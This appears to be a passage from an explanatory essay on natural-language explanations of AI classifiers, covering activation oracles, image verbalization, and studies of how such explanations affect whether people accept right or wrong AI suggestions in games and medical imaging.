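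Oracles share the autoencoders' other problems. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list invented and vague answers among the main ones, and note that oracles are hard to evaluate because they can recover the input text. Their changes to the training made oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) observes that the answers come without any sign of how certain they are. Oracles may also fail to mention a concept that the activations represent, a blind spot studied in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), so an omission is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

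### Back to pictures

Work on pictures has mostly used vision–language models, which already pass image information to a language network. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) starts from the parts of such a model that read printed letters. These parts are useful because their correct output is clear. A picture of the letters b-i-r-d corresponds to the word "bird", while a photograph of a bird could correspond to "animal", "feathers" or "small". The researchers used these parts to turn the model's internal representation of any patch of a picture into words. In Qwen3-VL models, they could also use the same connection to edit what a patch represented, which is some evidence that the words describe something the model uses. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) also puts visual representations into words and steers them.

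Putting a plain image classifier's activity into words is harder, because an autoencoder's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, and a copy of the bird classifier can't generate text. Someone would have to train a separate language model to read the classifier's activations, as Puglisi and colleagues did for digits. Even a language model's activations may be difficult for a different language model to read. When Li and colleagues used Ministral to read Llama's activations, LIT's accuracy fell from 79% to zero on the currency question and to between 5% and 20% on the others.

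Even if it worked, the description would not fully explain the decision because, like the bird narrator's sentence, it would be the same for two classifiers that differ only in their last layer. The proposal *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* tries to explain more of the decision by describing how activations change between an earlier and a later layer of a language model.

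As with the couplet, a researcher could edit the description of a grebe photograph, changing "water" to "sand." They could then rebuild the activations from both versions and add the difference to the classifier's real activations, and the classifier's last layer would compute a new score. If the score for "Western Grebe" fell sharply for one classifier and stayed the same for the other, the researcher would have found a difference between the classifiers that the original description didn't reveal. The result would depend on the quality of the reconstructor, which might also change parts of the activations unrelated to water.

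## What explanations in words do to the people who read them

People who use an image classifier have to decide whether to accept each answer it gives. An explanation helps if it leads them to accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. But it could also lead them to accept more answers of both kinds, which is easy to mistake for help.

Suppose each case has two possible answers and the AI is right in a share $p$ of them. People agree with it in a share $a_R$ of the cases where it is right and a share $a_W$ of the cases where it is wrong. Their accuracy is then

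$$A = p\,a_R + (1-p)(1-a_W)$$

If an explanation makes people agree with the AI more often by the same amount $d$ when it is right and when it is wrong, their accuracy changes by $(2p-1)\,d$, where $p$ is the share of cases the AI gets right. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, 10 points more agreement adds 4 points of accuracy, although people have become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With an AI that is right 40% of the time, the same change lowers accuracy by 2 points. So a study has to count agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong answers separately. Two early projects, one on a video game and one on hip fractures, counted neither and asked people what they thought of the explanations.

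### A narrator for Frogger

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2017) set out to explain a program's moves as if a person had made them. The program played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road full of cars and then a river by jumping between logs. The researchers acknowledged that such explanations need not reflect how the program really decides.

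Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, which gave the team 225 moves with explanations. The team used these to write a grammar that generates similar sentences, so that they would know which kind of sentence suited which situation. A network then learned to translate each move, along with the positions before and after it, into a sentence. In new situations it produced the right kind of sentence 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common kind would have been right 17% to 20% of the time.

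The narrator's input says nothing about why the program moved, so the two-classifier argument applies to it.

The team asked 53 online participants to imagine they were trapped under a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch food. The participants watched three robots that behaved identically but communicated differently. One gave the narrator's reasons, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed the numerical values of its options. The robot that gave reasons got the most first-place rankings for satisfaction, and the one that displayed numbers got the most last-place rankings. One participant said the robot that gave reasons "felt like a friend".

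A program that learns Frogger by Q-learning, a standard method, estimates a value for each possible move and usually picks the move with the highest value. For such a program, the numbers would be closer to the real cause of a move than anything the other two robots said. The ranking is reasonable because bare numbers are no use to most people, but it puts the most faithful of the three explanations last.

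In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) replaced the grammar with people's own words. They changed the game to pause for ten seconds after each move and switch on the player's microphone. Together, sixty players explained over 2,000 moves. The team also stopped using the word "rationalization", partly because it can suggest making excuses.

In the main study, 128 people watched videos of five moves. Each came with three explanations: the narrator's, one picked at random from the players' explanations, and the one that three researchers considered best. Participants rated how far each explanation justified the move, sounded human, helped them understand the move and gave them confidence in the frog. On all four, they rated the narrator's explanations above the random ones and below the best human ones. A random explanation is easy to improve on, since it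 may mention a log when the frog is on the road, and the team says this comparison shows only that the narrator's sentences aren't nonsense.

These ratings could measure only plausibility in this study, because human players, not a trained program, made the moves that the narrator explained in the videos.

Another 65 people compared two versions of the narrator. One received only the 7-by-7 block of squares around the frog, while the other received the whole board and wrote longer explanations that seemed to show planning. Participants preferred the whole-board version by 48 to 15 for confidence in the program, 46 to 17 for explaining a mistake, and 45 to 18 for explaining an unexpected move. One participant said that this version "thinks about future steps", and another expected to use its explanations to find and fix faults.

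But the team had found that a Q-learning program plays well when it receives information about only a limited area around the frog. If the whole-board narrator spoke for that program, it could cite logs outside that area, and the apparent planning would come from the players whose sentences the narrator had learned to imitate. Anyone who used those sentences to repair the program would be looking for a plan that didn't exist. Georgia Tech's announcement of the work said the explanations were designed to "inspire trust", but people would want to trust the program only if it deserved it.

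### Explaining hip fractures to doctors

In *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*, Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018) added a narrator to a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays about as well as a radiologist. As with the birds, they kept the detector's weights fixed and trained only the narrator. Sentences from the original hospital reports varied too much for the narrator to imitate well, so a radiologist spent under three hours labelling all 4,010 fractures by features such as how far the bone had moved. Software turned the labels into sentences with a fixed pattern and a vocabulary of 26 words.

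The radiologist then checked the narrator's sentences for 200 new fractures. The sentences gave an appropriate location for 90% of the fractures, compared with 99% for the hospital reports, and described the type of break appropriately for 98%, compared with 78% for the reports. The detector had never learned to tell one type of break from another, but its activations evidently contained enough information to do so. These results don't show whether the detector used that information to find the fractures.

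Five doctors scored three forms of explanation for 30 cases on a scale from 1 to 10. The team told them to assume the diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source. Saliency maps, which highlight parts of the picture, averaged 4.4, sentences averaged 7.0, and the two together averaged 8.8.

All 30 cases were real fractures, so the doctors had no false alarms to catch. Gale and colleagues also didn't measure whether the explanations changed anyone's diagnosis. They argue that doctors want the sort of explanation other doctors give them, even though it "may not accurately reflect the decision making process". The scores support the claim about what doctors want, at least for these five doctors.

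### When the advice is wrong

People can follow bad advice from a machine even when it comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An explanation in words could have reduced these errors or increased them.

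In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested how explanations affect people's judgments of chest X-rays. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI model suggested a condition, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. They saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. The same classifier made all of them, though the participants believed they were using four different AI models.

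The narrator worked much like the one for birds, but it was trained on sentences from real radiology reports. Three radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right and rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. These two judgements don't always match, because an explanation can describe an X-ray accurately but support the wrong diagnosis, or contain errors but support the right one.

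| Cases | Effect on participants' accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | No significant difference between the four conditions |
| Suggestion wrong | Text alone: 7.3 below text with a map, 6.2 below a map alone |
| Suggestion wrong, explanation mostly correct | Text alone: 10.1 below no explanation |
| Suggestion right, explanation mostly incorrect | Text alone: 6.6 above a map alone, 5.7 above text with a map |
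| Explanation correct when the suggestion was right, incorrect when it was wrong | Text with a map: 6.3 above no explanation, 7.1 above text alone, 4.5 above a map alone |

("Mostly correct" here means in the better half of the explanations. The figures are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between X-rays.)

Text explanations alone made people accept more suggestions, 67.3% compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This made them more accurate when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, and less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. These effects cancelled out, so a study that reported only overall accuracy would not have shown the problem.

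On average, participants liked the model with text best, followed closely by the one with text and a map. They liked the one with only a map least, even less than the one with no explanation. They also thought the model with only a map was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Participants spent longer on an X-ray with text, about 43 seconds compared with 36 seconds for one with no explanation.

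The result for mostly correct explanations points to a problem with improving narrators by checking their sentences against the picture, as the phrase-critic does for birds. More accurate sentences are an improvement when the label is right, but their accurate details can make a wrong label more convincing. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the lung's air sacs), and its explanations, which the radiologists had rated highly, misled participants into agreeing.

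These effects are moderate, and each participant saw only about six wrong suggestions in each condition. When Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, some of the effects were no longer statistically significant, but the benefit of text with a map, shown in the table's last row, still was. Elsewhere they report what seems to be the same gain over no explanation as 4.3 points instead of 6.3. We also can't tell from the study whether faithful explanations would have worked better, because the radiologists rated medical correctness and nobody knew the classifier's reasons.

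### Newer narrators

Language models have made it much easier to add explanations in words to an existing classifier. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, a 2026 review of AI for ear infections, describes a system in which a language model explains an image classifier's output but can't override it. The review notes that this design isn't evidence that the explanations improve anyone's decisions.

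In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss (2026) had language models that accept images explain the charts and heatmaps that other explanation methods produce. In a preregistered experiment, 128 people saw these visualisations with and without the text. On five-point scales, the text raised their sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. The gain was largest for those who knew least about explainable AI, who are probably also the least able to notice a bad explanation. As with Frogger, these ratings are people's impressions and don't show whether anyone understood more.

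*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) reports a direct test of reliance on text answers, a preregistered experiment with 308 people who used a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether the answers were correct or not. The algebra shows the danger of this pattern, which would look like an improvement with any model that is usually right.

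Some studies report that explanations helped. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, had 4,302 people without medical training classify written radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and AI explanations improved their performance. Participants could check the explanation against the full report. However, they may also have improved overall by agreeing more often with an AI that was usually correct.

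*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, includes a study of clinicians in which the researchers varied whether the AI's recommendation was right. Explanations improved performance on a measure that counted both accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Over-reliance is therefore not inevitable, and the review links it to time pressure and to explanations that people found highly reassuring.

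### When readers caught errors

In the studies where people caught more errors, they usually had something besides a fluent explanation to judge by. In the chest X-ray study, they had a saliency map. Participants who rightly rejected a suggestion found its map more useful the less accurate the map was, presumably because a highlight in the wrong part of the lung is easy to spot. Inaccurate text didn't have this effect. A sentence about the wrong part of the lung can be as fluent as a correct one, so a reader has to check it against the X-ray to find the error.

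The map also made text safer when the suggestion was wrong. But when the quality of the map didn't match that of the suggestion, for example an accurate map with a wrong diagnosis, participants given only a map were 4.9 points less accurate than those given no explanation.

Visible flaws in an explanation can warn readers. Kim, Vaughan and Liao found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and also when the answer came with sources. This gives developers a reason not to edit out inconsistencies. If the language network learned to write more coherently without becoming more faithful, readers would lose one of the few signs of trouble they can detect without help.

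It also matters whether people look at the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports a 2026 experiment in which people read chest X-rays with AI advice, some of it wrong. When the advice was wrong, people given explanations designed for checking looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often and spent longer on the X-ray. They were also less likely to adopt wrong advice without checking it. They rejected more of the wrong advice too, but that difference was too uncertain to count as a finding. Looking again at an X-ray helps only people who can recognise what it shows. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

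Some users, such as blind people who ask a vision–language model what is in a photograph, can't check the picture. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) proposes giving them two scores with each explanation. Visual fidelity measures how well the explanation matches the picture, and contrastiveness measures how well its details distinguish the model's answer from plausible alternatives. The bird narrator's developers pursued much the same qualities with the phrase-critic and the reward for identifying the species, but they used these tools to improve the sentences and didn't show readers the scores.

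In the experiment, participants had to judge whether the model's answer was right without seeing the picture. The scores improved their accuracy by 11.1% and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4%. Neither score measures what caused the answer. The scores help because explanations of wrong answers tend to score lower, so they would not help participants catch a wrong answer whose explanation fits the picture well.
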